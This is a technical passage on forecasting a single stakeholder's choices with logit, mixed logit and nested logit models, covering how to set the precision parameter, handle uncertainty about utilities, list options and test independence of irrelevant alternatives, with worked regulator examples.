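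A short record of choices gives an imprecise estimate of β. If the stakeholder chose the better option 73 times out of 100, an approximate 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.55 to 1.44. With 15 out of 20, it runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, which would allow almost any of the forecasts in the first table. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reports a simulation of this problem for a two-player game. Turocy set the true precision at 1.5, generated 50 plays from the model and estimated the precision from them, then repeated this 100 times. Half of the estimates fell between 1.05 and 1.88, but the lowest was 0 and the highest was 5.2. Because the model itself generated the plays, all of this variation came from the small samples.

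The best-fitting β may also have no finite value. If the regulator chose approval over rejection in all 20 cases, a higher β always fits better, so the record gives only a lower limit. With a utility gap of 2, any β below about 0.9 would produce 20 such choices in a row less than 5% of the time. Choices between options with closer utilities would provide more information.

A precision estimate of zero may mean that the utilities are wrong. Turocy found an example in an experiment by Jack Ochs, in which two players each chose between two actions. Turocy fitted the last four rounds by two methods. The first assumed a quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond to each other by the logit rule, and gave an effectively infinite precision. The second applied the logit formula to the expected payoffs given opponents' actual behaviour. It gave zero because the players in both roles had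 more often taken the action with the lower expected payoff. If a regulator regularly takes options that the analyst considers worse, the analyst should revise the utilities before concluding that the regulator chooses at random.

Smaller errors in the utilities have a similar effect. A choice that follows from the regulator's true preferences looks like a mistake if the analyst has those preferences wrong, so the fitted β is lower than it would be with perfect estimates. The lower β is useful if forecasts will rely on equally imperfect utilities, but it counts uncertainty about the utilities twice if the analyst later averages over possible utilities as well.

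The stakeholder may also have been less experienced when she made her older choices. Westveld and Hoff (2010) studied students who repeatedly played the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game or pass. A model fitted the choices better when the students' errors in judging utility could change with experience. A regulator's decisions from her first month may therefore give the wrong β for her tenth year.

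### Anchoring β on a judged probability

For many stakeholders there is no usable record. The analyst can then ask someone who knows the stakeholder for a single probability. Suppose a former colleague thinks the regulator would approve 95% of applications like this one if the only alternative were rejection. The utility gap is 2, so

β = ln(0.95/0.05) / 2 = 1.47.

With this β, the forecast for the full list is 0.653 for approval, 0.313 for conditions and 0.034 for rejection. The colleague must consider only the two options used to set β, because the probability of approval would be lower with the full list and the formula would then give the wrong β.

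Very high probabilities make poor anchors because few people can reliably tell 95% from 99% when they judge someone else's behaviour, and the forecast is sensitive to such differences. If the colleague had said 90%, β would be 1.10 and rejection would have a 6.6% chance in the full forecast. If she had said 99%, β would be 2.30 and the chance would be 0.8%.

Probabilities near one half have the opposite weakness, because the utility gap is small and magnifies any mistake. A judgment of 62% that should have been 57% makes β about 70% too high. An error of five percentage points changes β least, by 20 to 25%, when the true probability is a little above 80%. At β = 1, the regulator would choose conditions over rejection 82% of the time, so that pair would be a better anchor than approval and rejection.

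A second judgment can be used to check the utilities and β. With β = 1.47, the model predicts that the regulator will choose full approval over conditions about 68% of the time when those are the only options. If the colleague says 65%, the utilities and β fit her view reasonably well. If she says 90%, no single β can match both judgments, and the estimated gap between approval and conditions is probably too small.

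The colleague's 95% may also reflect her doubts about what the regulator wants. Someone unsure of the regulator's preferences will avoid extreme probabilities even if the regulator is perfectly consistent. The analyst should therefore ask whether the number reflects how often the regulator's choice would vary or how well the colleague knows her preferences.

### Borrowing a published value

An analyst with neither a record nor a knowledgeable judge may turn to estimates for other people. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 4 to 16 for utilities scaled from 0 to 1, citing several laboratory experiments and a study by James Pita and colleagues of attackers in security games. The paper is about the market for language models, where customers choose between providers according to quality and price. Values in that market are around half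 a cent, so the paper multiplies the range by 200 and uses 800 to 3,200.

To check the range against the experiments, the analyst has to multiply each fitted precision by the range of payoffs in its game. The last column shows the results. Turocy gives the figures for three laboratory games that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey analysed in 1995, with payoffs in 1982 US cents. For the security games, Yang and colleagues fitted one precision to data from their own players and another to data from Pita's team.

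| Choices | Estimate from | Fitted precision | Range of payoffs | Precision on a 0–1 payoff scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, plays 1–16 | Turocy | 1.85 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| Ochs, plays 17–32 | Turocy | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Ochs, plays 33–48 | Turocy | 3.31 | 1.11 | 3.7 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | Turocy | 0.25 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| O'Neill | Turocy | 1.3 | 9.1 | 12 |
| Security game, Yang's players | Yang and colleagues | 0.55 | 20 | 11 |
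| Security game, Pita's players | Yang and colleagues | 0.76 | about 20 | 15 |

The range of 4 to 16 covers the estimates from the security games and O'Neill's game. The estimates from the other two laboratory games fall below it, except in the last four rounds of Ochs's experiment, where the estimate was effectively infinite. A range starting at 2 would therefore describe these results better.

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that a precision of 1.05 gave the best fit to a set of two-player games run by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura. Although 1.05 is close to the default β = 1, it isn't evidence for that default, because measuring the payoffs in different units would have given a different number.

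A more serious difficulty is that players in these games chose between actions with uncertain payoffs, not between the payoffs themselves. In the first 16 plays of Ochs's game, one player's two actions had average payoffs of 0.41 and 0.18 cents, a gap of about a fifth of the full payoff range. A precision of 2.1 on the 0–1 payoff scale therefore predicts that this player takes the better action about 60% of the time. An analyst who sets the regulator's best option to 1 and her worst to 0, then uses the same 2.1, will predict that she chooses the best over the worst 89% of the time, even though the experiment never tested a gap that wide.

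The security games have the same problem. One gate in Yang's game was worth 8 points if it was unguarded and −3 if it was guarded. With a 59% chance of a guard, its expected payoff was about 1.5 points. Individual payoffs could range from −10 to 10, but the expected payoffs of the eight gates would usually be much closer together. If the expected payoffs of the best and worst gates differed by 5 points, the fitted precision of 0.55 would be 2.75 when rescaled by that difference, compared with 11 when rescaled by the full 20-point range.

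The people and the stakes differ too. Yang's players were online workers who earned or lost one cent per point, and a regulator deciding about a major company has far more reason to think carefully. A published β also depends on which motives the researchers included in their model of utility. When Yang and colleagues added a separate attraction to the least guarded gate, their estimate of the precision on expected payoffs rose from 0.55 to 0.60.

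The borrowed range of β allows very different predictions for the regulator. With utilities on a 0–1 scale, β = 4 gives full approval a 72% chance and rejection a 1.3% chance. At β = 16, full approval has a 98% chance and rejection has a chance of about one in nine million.

Even so, a rough value can be much better than assuming no noise. In games outside the fitting sample, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual shares of attacks on the eight gates. The distance was 0.22 with precision set to 0.55 and 0.23 with precision set to 0.76. For a model in which attackers always chose the best gate, the distance was 0.76. The two fitted values also led to defences that worked about equally well. An analyst with no better information could try several values, perhaps from 2 to 16 for utilities on a 0–1 scale, and see whether her decision changes. If it does, even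 one probability estimated by someone who knows the stakeholder is probably more useful than further reading about laboratory games.

### A language model's randomness is not the stakeholder's

When a language model estimates the regulator's utilities, its output is also partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is the logit formula with 1/T in place of β, but T only controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A temperature of 1 therefore does not imply that the regulator's choices have a precision of 1, and the model's repeated answers do not give the regulator's choice probabilities.

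But a language model's scores describe which text is likely to come next, and the user can change the temperature without changing how predictable the stakeholder is. Suppose an analyst uses a model to predict which of two options a regulator would take, and at T = 1 the output is "approve" 60% of the time and "conditions" 40%. If each output is a single token and no others are possible, lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds and raises the share of "approve" to 69%. At T = 0.25 the share is 84%, and at a temperature of zero the output is always "approve".

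Even at a temperature of 1, the spread of the answers mostly reflects how much information the model has about the stakeholder and how the question is worded. If a regulator is famous for changing her mind, her β is low, but a model with good information about her might still give her utilities as 2, 1.5 and 0 every time. Another regulator might decide the same way every time but have left almost no public record, so the model's answers about her could vary widely. In both cases, treating the spread as the stakeholder's noise gets the forecast wrong.

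Variation in the estimated utilities reflects the analyst's uncertainty about V, and she can account for it by averaging over possible utilities. She can learn about β by asking a model to estimate a probability, such as how often this regulator would choose conditions over rejection. The anchor, like the former colleague's 95%, is the number the model gives, not how often it repeats that number. If she has some of the regulator's real choices, she can also use the log-odds of the model's answers as rough utility gaps and fit β to those choices, which corrects for answers that are too uniform or too varied.

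When the language model is the stakeholder, its sampling randomness is part of the noise in its choices. The analyst can fit β to those choices, but the result holds only for the temperature and type of prompt she used. For a choice made in a single token, halving the temperature doubles β. If the model reasons in writing before it chooses, the temperature affects every step of the reasoning, so she has to measure β again at the new temperature. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* treats its fitted precision as a description of how sharply a model's choices respond to one chosen measure of utility, so it does not compare that precision with estimates for people.

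## Allowing for uncertainty about the utilities

Suppose the regulator can only approve or reject an application, and the analyst estimates that approval is worth 2 more to the regulator than rejection. If that gap is exactly right, the logit formula gives approval a probability of 0.881 at β = 1. But suppose the analyst thinks the regulator is equally likely to favour the project strongly (a gap of 4) or not care about it (a gap of 0). The average gap is still 2, but the two cases give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.5, which average 0.741.

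The forecast falls because the logit curve flattens as the gap grows. Raising the gap from 2 to 4 adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of approval, while lowering it from 2 to 0 subtracts 38. An analyst who puts only the best estimate into the formula ignores this difference and gets an overconfident forecast.

### Variability and ignorance

The 0.881 forecast falls short of 1 only because the regulator's choices vary, as they would even if the analyst knew her utilities perfectly. The 0.741 forecast also reflects the analyst's uncertainty about those utilities. A frank talk with the regulator's deputy might move the 0.741 to 0.5 or 0.982, but learning more about the regulator's general preferences would not change the 0.881.

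The boundary between noise and uncertainty about V depends on what the analyst counts as utility. The minister's telephone call about one application belongs in the noise, but a lasting dislike of the company would affect every application it makes, so uncertainty about that dislike belongs in the estimate of V.

When there are two options and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given amount, averaging always moves the forecast towards one half. Lopsided uncertainty can move it past one half. If the gap is −0.5 with probability 0.9 and 24.5 with probability 0.1, its average is again 2, but the chance of approval is only 44%. The average favours approval because of the unlikely value of 24.5, while in the likely case the regulator leans towards rejection.

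### Averaging over possible utilities

The general procedure has three steps. The analyst draws a full set of utilities from a distribution that describes what the regulator might want, computes the choice probabilities for that set, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the average of the probabilities. In symbols,

P_i = ∫ [exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j)] f(V) dV,

where f is the distribution of possible utilities. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of each probability is at most 1.6 percentage points.

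Suppose the options in the regulator's full list have known utilities of 2 for approval and 1.5 for conditions, but the utility of rejection is equally likely to be −2 or 2.

| Utility of rejection | Approve | Approve with conditions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best estimate) | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |
| −2 | 61.5% | 37.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 23.3% | 38.4% |
| Average of −2 and 2 | 50.0% | 30.3% | 19.7% |

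Allowing for uncertainty about the utility of rejection makes the estimated probability of rejection two and a half times as high. For an analyst who worries mainly about rejection, this matters more than the choice between Gumbel and normal noise.

The analyst should sample the utilities jointly, because their errors are often related. For example, if she doesn't know how far the regulator trusts the company, her errors in the utilities of the two forms of approval will be related. She can also sample β if she is unsure of it. But if β was fitted using equally uncertain utilities, it already reflects that uncertainty, and sampling the utilities as well would count it twice.

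Normal noise makes the calculation easier for two options. If the analyst's uncertainty about the gap is also normal, the two variances add. With a mean gap of 2, a standard deviation of 2 and noise with the same variance as logit noise at β = 1 (3.29), the chance of approval is Φ(2/√(3.29 + 4)), or 0.771. Averaging the logit formula over the same distribution gives 0.775. Both are higher than the 0.741 from the two-point distribution, which has the same mean and standard deviation, so the result also depends somewhat on the shape of the uncertainty.

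### Mixed logit

Economists call this average of logit formulas a mixed logit model. They usually use it when people in a population give different weights to an option's attributes, such as the price and speed of a train journey. The first applications were apparently two models of demand for cars in 1980, though Train says the method became fully practical only with computer simulation. If the weights can take only a few values, the model is called a latent class model. The regulator with a gap of 0 or 4 is an example with two classes. A language model's answers may likewise come from a mixture of several orderings.

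For a single stakeholder, the distribution describes the analyst's beliefs about her utilities instead of how utilities vary across a population. If the analyst knows how utilities vary among regulators, for example, and knows nothing that sets this regulator apart, the population distribution is also a reasonable belief about her utilities.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their theorem has several conditions:

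- The observed attributes of the options and the observed characteristics of the decision-makers stay within closed and bounded ranges.
- The number of options has an upper limit, and no two options become indistinguishable in their observed attributes.
- Utility is a bounded, continuous function of the observed and unobserved factors, and similar options or people have similar distributions of unobserved factors.
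- Ties for the highest utility have zero probability.

Then, for any margin of error above zero, some mixed logit model gives choice probabilities within that margin for every choice set and every decision-maker covered.

The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial that has random coefficients, then adds a small amount of Gumbel noise. As this noise shrinks, the option with the highest polynomial utility is almost always chosen under the logit formula, so the random coefficients account for nearly all the randomness in the choice. An analyst who wants correlated or unequal normal noise can therefore include it in the random draws of V and still use the logit formula.

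The theorem doesn't specify which distribution to use or how many polynomial terms the model needs. McFadden and Train also warn that the data may fail to identify the model's parameters. A model that can reproduce almost any pattern of choices makes no definite forecast until the analyst specifies the distribution, and the theorem is not evidence that a particular distribution is right.

Many applied models also lack the flexibility the theorem describes, because they use few attributes and no polynomial terms. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, showed when such a model can approximate every random utility model for a fixed list of options and the smaller sets drawn from it. The number of attributes generally has to be at least the number of options minus one. In sales data on four DVDs described by two attributes, a linear mixed logit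 model failed to closely approximate half of the possible preference rankings.

For example, if leniency is the only attribute of the regulator's options, with values of 0 for rejection, 1 for conditions and 2 for approval, then any weight on leniency puts conditions in the middle. Adding a constant to the utility of conditions lets them come first, but then no weight can put them last, so the model can't represent a group in which some regulators like conditions best and others like them least. Giving each option its own random utility, as in the table above, avoids this restriction.

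### Repeated choices

A forecast of one decision depends only on the average probability, so the analyst could reproduce the 0.741 by keeping the gap at 2 and lowering β to 0.53. This shortcut doesn't work for repeated decisions if the unknown gap stays the same. If the gap and the noise are both redrawn for each decision, the chance that the regulator approves twice is 0.741², or 0.549. If the gap stays the same and only the noise is redrawn, the chance is (0.5² + 0.982²)/2, or 0.607. The chance that she makes the same choice twice, whether she approves or rejects, is 0.616 in the first case and 0.732 in the second.

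The difference grows with the number of decisions. Fresh draws give a 5% chance that she approves ten applications in a row, while a fixed gap gives 42%.

The first decision also provides information about the second. Approval is more likely with a gap of 4 than with a gap of 0 (0.982 against 0.5), so after one approval, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the larger gap from 50% to 66%. The forecast for the next application becomes

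0.66 × 0.982 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.819.

A rejection would change the analyst's forecast much more, because a regulator with a gap of 4 rejects less than 2% of the time. The probability of the larger gap would fall to 3.5%, and the next forecast would fall to 0.517. After five approvals and no rejections, the forecast would be 0.966. If the analyst had known from the start that the gap was 2, none of these decisions would change the forecast of 0.881.

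Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, give a general form of this update. For each draw of the utilities, the analyst multiplies the logit probabilities of all the observed choices, then averages the products over the draws. The updated forecast is this average with the next choice included, divided by the average without it. For the regulator, this is 0.607/0.741, or 0.819 again.

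A simulation of the method used 300 customers whose weights on two attributes varied with a standard deviation of 1. Before any choices, the estimated weights differed from the true ones by 0.8 on average. The error fell to about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten and 0.25 after fifty. Estimates for real customers would probably be worse, because the simulation used the true distribution of weights in the population.

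Revelt and Train also applied the method to a survey in which householders made 8 to 12 hypothetical choices among electricity suppliers. They left each person's last answer out of the fitting and then predicted it. The predictions were far more accurate when they used that person's earlier answers than when they used the population distribution alone. The respondents answered everything in one sitting, so their preferences had little time to change. A regulator's decisions may be years apart, in which case an old approval should count for less.

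An earlier decision can also change a later one. If the regulator feels bound by precedent, approving the first application makes her more likely to approve the second, even if she had no lasting preference before. In a short record of decisions, this is hard to distinguish from a stable preference that the analyst didn't know about. The difference can matter because a company that knew she followed precedent might submit its strongest application first.

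### Simulating an opponent's best action

When the analyst has few past choices to learn from, the distribution of utilities has to come mostly from judgment. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a method for this in 2009, which they called adversarial risk analysis. It supports one decision-maker, often called the defender, whose best action depends on what an opponent will do. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, set out the simulation for an organisation that fears an attack by one of its own employees:

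1. Draw a utility function for the attacker, his beliefs about the outcome of each pair of actions, and his beliefs about what the defender will do.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each action open to him.
3. Record the action with the highest expected utility.

The forecast probability of each attacker action is the share of many simulated runs in which it is his best choice. The defender then chooses her best action given this forecast. If the attacker sees her move before he acts, the simulation uses that move instead of his beliefs about it.

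In this basic version, the attacker always takes his best action, so the forecast includes the analyst's ignorance of the utilities but no variability in the attacker's choices. If the utility gap between two actions is normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the better-looking action is best in 84% of runs. Adding logit noise at β = 1 lowers its probability to 77.5%. To add this noise, the analyst records the logit probabilities of all the actions in the third step and averages them over the runs at the end.

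*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates uncertainty about the opponent's utilities, beliefs and resources from uncertainty about how he makes decisions. An analyst might give a one-third probability to each of three decision rules and combine the forecasts. Banks and colleagues admit that collecting these inputs takes significant effort.

One of their examples shows how much the inputs can matter. Daphne and Apollo submit sealed bids for a rare book. Daphne represents the book's value to Apollo with a triangular distribution from $140 to $200, peaking at $170. She thinks he will bid 90% of its value to him, so she gives her own bid of $156 about a 60% chance of winning. If she had placed all his possible values $10 lower, she would give the same bid an 85% chance.

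The 90% depends on what Apollo expects of Daphne. In the example, he thinks she bids about 90% of her own value on average. If he expected about 80%, with a distribution of the same form, his best bid would be 80% of his value. Daphne's $156 would then win about 99% of the time under her original beliefs about his values. She has little evidence about what he expects of her, yet this input can change the forecast more than a $10 error in his valuation can.

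Banks and colleagues report that the method's recommendations tend to be more robust than those of standard game theory, which relies on point estimates of the opponent's utilities. But the distributions help only if they are wide enough to include the true utilities. If the highest utility the analyst allows for one action is below the lowest she allows for another, the first action gets a probability of zero, so she needs to choose the limits of each distribution as carefully as its centre.

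The simulation is quick for a short list of actions, but the amount of computation grows rapidly when both sides divide resources among several targets. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, calculated that solving one such model exactly would take over a million computations for two targets and about ten quadrillion for five.

### Recovering utilities from a group's choices

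The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues use probabilistic inversion to estimate how utilities vary across a group of stakeholders. Given a distribution of utilities, it is easy to calculate what share of the group would choose each option. Probabilistic inversion works backwards from the observed shares to a distribution that would produce them.

In *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, Neslo and Cooke (2011) start with a large sample of imaginary stakeholders, each with randomly drawn utilities, and work out what each would choose. They then adjust the stakeholders' weights until the weighted choices match the real ones. If half the real group chose option A but only a fifth of the imaginary group did, the first adjustment multiplies the weight of each imaginary stakeholder who chose A by 2.5. Adjusting the weights to match one question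 can disturb the match on another, so the computer goes through the questions repeatedly.

The method needs a group's choices or rankings and a starting distribution for the utilities. When some distribution can match the data exactly, the usual algorithm finds the matching distribution closest to the starting one. Anything the data don't determine therefore comes from the starting distribution.

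The choice of starting distribution can greatly change forecasts for a different list of options. In a hypothetical survey, 57% of regulators would approve an application, 35% would attach conditions and 8% would reject it. If the starting distribution draws each utility independently from the same range, half of those who chose conditions prefer approval to rejection, so 74.5% would approve if the conditional option were removed. If the starting distribution is instead restricted so that everyone who likes conditions best prefers approval to rejection, the forecast is 92%. Both versions match the survey exactly, so the analyst needs to ask regulators which they prefer between approval and rejection alone.

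Neslo and Cooke applied the method to 19 people's rankings of 17 health states, which were split into five overlapping groups of five. When each state had its own utility, the model reproduced the rankings almost perfectly, but it is so flexible that this is weak evidence for it. A simpler model based on six attributes, such as pain and mobility, also fitted well. Pain was the most important attribute when they fitted all the groups together, but self-care was when they fitted the groups separately.

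They also fitted the models to the ranks that more than 30% of people had given a health state, then predicted how often people had given the less popular ranks. The attribute model predicted individual frequencies poorly, although its predictions were closer on average. The model with a separate utility for each state did better.

Their method treats each stakeholder as perfectly consistent, so it attributes all variation in the choices to differences between people. But 6 of the 19 reversed at least one preference when the same pair of health states appeared in two groups. Neslo and Cooke left these people out of most of the analysis, which improved the fit but removed the clearest evidence of variability within a person. If a group's members choose inconsistently, an analyst could give each imaginary stakeholder logit choice probabilities instead of a single choice. Repeating questions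 would help to set β. The analyst could then use the recovered distribution as the starting belief about one member and update it with her own choices.

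## Listing the options and handling similar ones

Each choice probability is one option's share of a total over all the listed options. If the analyst adds, drops or splits an option, every probability can change, even though the regulator's preferences haven't.

### What belongs on the list

The list should cover everything the regulator might do, and no two options should be able to happen together. Delay and doing nothing are the easiest options to forget, because neither looks like a decision. Suppose postponing the application has a utility of 1 for the regulator. At β = 1, adding this option lowers the forecast probability of approval from 57.4% to 47.4%. The other probabilities are then 28.7% for conditions, 17.4% for postponement and 6.4% for rejection.

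Inaction can also need its own entry even when it has the same result as another option. If applications lapse after 90 days without a decision, the company loses whether the regulator rejects its application or does nothing, but the regulator may find it much easier to do nothing than to sign a rejection. An analyst who asks only how much the regulator wants to reject the company would miss this difference.

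The wording of an entry also affects its utility. "Approve with conditions" covers many possible decisions, with conditions ranging from an annual report to a ban on night operations. The estimate of 1.5 might refer to a typical set of conditions or to the set the regulator likes best. Whoever supplies the estimate needs to know which, because the analyst may later want to list the versions separately.

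### Why a third option never changes the odds

Under the logit model, the odds between options i and j are

P_i / P_j = exp(βV_i) / exp(βV_j) = exp(β(V_i − V_j)),

because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. No third option appears in the result, so the model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that Luce took as his axiom.

*Nested Logit Model*, a chapter on transport forecasting, explains that under the logit formula a new way to travel must take riders from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Likewise, adding postponement to the regulator's options removed 17.4% of each other option's probability. But she might postpone only when she would otherwise have attached conditions. Approval would then stay at 57.4% and rejection at 7.8%, while conditions would fall from 34.8% to 17.4%. The logit formula can't produce this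 pattern from the original utilities.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection in his 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then added a second recording of the same symphony under a different conductor. Transport researchers use buses instead. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, a car and a bus take equally long and only travel time matters, so the logit model gives each a probability of one half. Some of the buses are red and the others blue. If the analyst lists the two colours separately, the model gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus one third each, even though colour doesn't affect travel time. A sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and give each colour a quarter.

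The error arises because the logit model draws a separate, independent noise term for each colour of bus, even though nearly everything that makes a commuter like or dislike the red bus applies to the blue one too. With two independent draws, the buses have two chances to beat the car.

### Splitting an option

The same thing happens if the analyst replaces "approve with conditions" with "approve with reports every three months" and "approve with reports every four months", both with a utility of 1.5. The weights are now 7.389 for full approval, 4.482 for each conditional approval and 1 for rejection. The two conditional approvals have a combined probability of 8.963/17.352, or 0.517, compared with 0.348 for the single option. The probability of full approval falls from 0.574 to 0.426, so conditional approval is now the most likely result, although nothing about the regulator has changed.

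A higher joint probability can be correct. If one version requires a financial guarantee and the other an outside inspector, the regulator's feelings about the two may vary independently. Listing both then gives her a real second chance to find conditions she likes, so 0.517 may be right. The analyst has to judge how much of the noise the versions share.

A simpler mistake is to count the family twice by giving each version the full 1.5 when that figure already described the whole family. At β = 1, subtracting (ln 2)/β from each version's utility leaves 0.807 and restores the joint probability of 0.348. With k equally attractive versions, the analyst subtracts (ln k)/β.

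### Nested logit

The nested logit model puts similar options into groups, called nests, whose members share part of their noise. Each nest k has a dissimilarity parameter λ_k between 0 and 1. The analyst first adds up the weights within the nest, using utilities divided by λ_k:

S_k = Σ_{j in k} exp(βV_j / λ_k).

The probability that the stakeholder chooses something from nest k, and the probability of option i once she has settled on that nest, are

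P(k) = S_k^{λ_k} / Σ_m S_m^{λ_m} and P(i | k) = exp(βV_i / λ_k) / S_k.

Multiplying the two gives the probability of option i. An option that is not similar to any other forms its own nest and still has weight exp(βV).

For the two sets of reporting conditions with λ = 0.5, S is 2 × e^3, or 40.17. Raising this to the power 0.5 gives the nest a weight of 6.338. The total weight is 7.389 + 6.338 + 1 = 14.727, so the two sets have a combined probability of 0.430. The next table gives the result for other values of λ.

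| λ | Approve | Conditions, both versions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 0.426 | 0.517 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 0.546 | 0.380 | 0.074 |
| close to 0 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |

As λ approaches zero, the versions become perfect duplicates, and the second one adds nothing to their combined probability of being chosen. The correlation between the noise in the two versions is 1 − λ², so at λ = 0.5 it is 0.75.

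The analyst can set λ from choices within the nest. Because similar options share noise, the stakeholder's choice between them depends more on their utilities than a choice between unrelated options does. With a utility gap of 0.5 and β = 1, ordinary logit predicts that she takes the better option 62% of the time. If she takes it 73% of the time, the odds are e^1 instead of e^0.5, so λ is 0.5. As with β, the analyst can use a former colleague's judgment instead of data.

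Nested logit only partly relaxes IIA. The ordinary logit rule still applies within a nest, as Greene notes in *Discrete Choice Modeling*. The odds between full approval and rejection also stay the same however many kinds of conditional approval the analyst lists. Each option belongs to only one nest, which is awkward for an option like a temporary licence that resembles both conditional approval and postponement.

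### Correlated normal noise and merging

Correlated normal noise can handle such overlaps because each pair of options can have its own correlation. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of conditions and the same noise variance as before, the normal model gives them a combined probability of about 0.44. This is close to the nested logit result, and part of the small difference existed before the split, when the normal model gave the single version 0.363 and the logit model gave it 0.348.

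The drawback is the number of values the analyst has to supply. Apart from the overall scale, four options have up to five separate variances and correlations that could affect the choice, and ten options have up to 44. She also has to simulate the probabilities, though a computer can do this almost instantly for a short list.

Merging the duplicates before the calculation takes the least work. The analyst lists "approve with conditions" once, gives it the utility of its best version, and gets a probability of 0.348. If she needs to know which version the regulator will pick, she can divide the 0.348 between them afterwards. Merging treats the versions as perfect duplicates, so it gives the family too little probability if their noise differs appreciably. It also depends entirely on her judgment of which options count as the same action.

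For most forecasts of a single stakeholder, merging obvious duplicates is probably enough. A nest makes sense for options that clearly belong together but that the stakeholder weighs separately. The analyst can then try λ at 0.2 and 0.8, and if her own decision is the same at both, the exact value doesn't matter.

### When a language model writes the list

A language model can list options in seconds, but it may list the same action several times in different words. For a regulator's decision, it might return full approval, rejection and five versions of conditional approval, such as "approve subject to monitoring", "grant a licence with reporting duties" and "approve provisionally under supervision". If each of the five has a utility of 1.5, ordinary logit gives them a joint probability of 0.728. If a second run listed only two of them, their joint probability would be 0.517. The forecast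 then depends on how many wordings the model happened to list. Requesting exactly ten options makes this worse, because the model has to reach ten even if it runs out of distinct actions.

The analyst can guard against this by asking what document the regulator would sign for each entry and what the company could do the next day. Entries with the same answers are one option. She should settle the list before anyone estimates utilities, so that wanting a particular forecast can't influence which entries she merges. She should also add delay and inaction if they are missing.

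Duplicates can cause a different distortion when a language model or similar system reads the whole list and outputs the probabilities directly. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They used it to sort bank customers' messages and other short texts into categories. For each text, they started with the right category and the strongest wrong category, then added a third option and measured how the odds between the first two changed.

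When the third option was a paraphrase of the wrong one, Luce's rule predicted that the right category's average probability would fall from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase much more like a duplicate than ordinary logit would. The paraphrase received only about a third of the two wordings' joint probability, though, so Jev didn't treat them as equals.

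Longer lists had larger effects. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant to the text, the odds between the original two typically changed by a factor of nearly three. Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes/no question about each option. This almost eliminated the influence of the other options, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was the right one 8.7 percentage points less often than when Jev saw the whole list. They fixed all the lists in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a language model repeats itself when it writes its own list.

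### Testing IIA

With a long enough record of choices, the analyst can test IIA. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published the standard test in 1984. It works because, if IIA holds, deleting an option from the list shouldn't change the utilities of the others.

Suppose an agency has several hundred decisions on file, and the analyst models the utility of each option with a weight on the applicant's safety record. She fits the logit model to all the decisions. Then she deletes one option, say rejection, drops every case that ended in rejection, and fits the model again to the remaining cases. Under IIA, both fits estimate the same weight, and the first is more precise because it uses more data. For a single weight, the test statistic is

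H = (b_short − b_full)² / (s_short² − s_full²),

where b is the estimated weight and s its standard error. With several weights, a matrix version of the same formula compares them all at once. If the weight is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.10 in the full fit, and 1.3 with a standard error of 0.15 in the short one, H is 0.09/0.0125 = 7.2. When IIA holds and the sample is large, H exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result would count against the logit model.

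The test needs features that vary from case to case. If the model has only one fixed utility per option, both fits reproduce the same ratios between the counts, with the same standard errors. H is then zero divided by zero and can't show whether IIA holds. In small samples, the denominator can be negative. A high H may also have another cause, such as an important feature the analyst left out, so it doesn't show which options belong in a nest.

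Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, use the logit formula for language models that pass answers to one another, and suggest switching to nested or mixed logit if tests reject IIA. Twenty decisions by one regulator are too few for a useful test. An analyst with only that much data could instead ask someone who knows the regulator whether a second version of the conditions would make outright approval less likely.

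### The limit of every random utility model

Nested logit, correlated normal noise and mixed logit all allow a new option to take more from some rivals than from others. None of them allows a new option to raise a rival's probability. This property is called regularity: for any list S that contains option i, and any new option z,

P(i from S) ≥ P(i from S with z added).

The proof is that if option i beats everything on the longer list under some draw of the noise, it also beats everything on the shorter list under that draw. This holds for any distribution of the noise, provided that adding z doesn't change the existing options' utilities or noise. So if the regulator approves 57.4% of the time when she has three options, no random utility model can predict that she will approve 60% of the time when a fourth is added.

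Experiments with decoys seem to break this rule. A decoy is a third option that is clearly worse than one of the first two (the target) but not the other (the competitor). *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported that decoys could raise the target's share of choices. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect.

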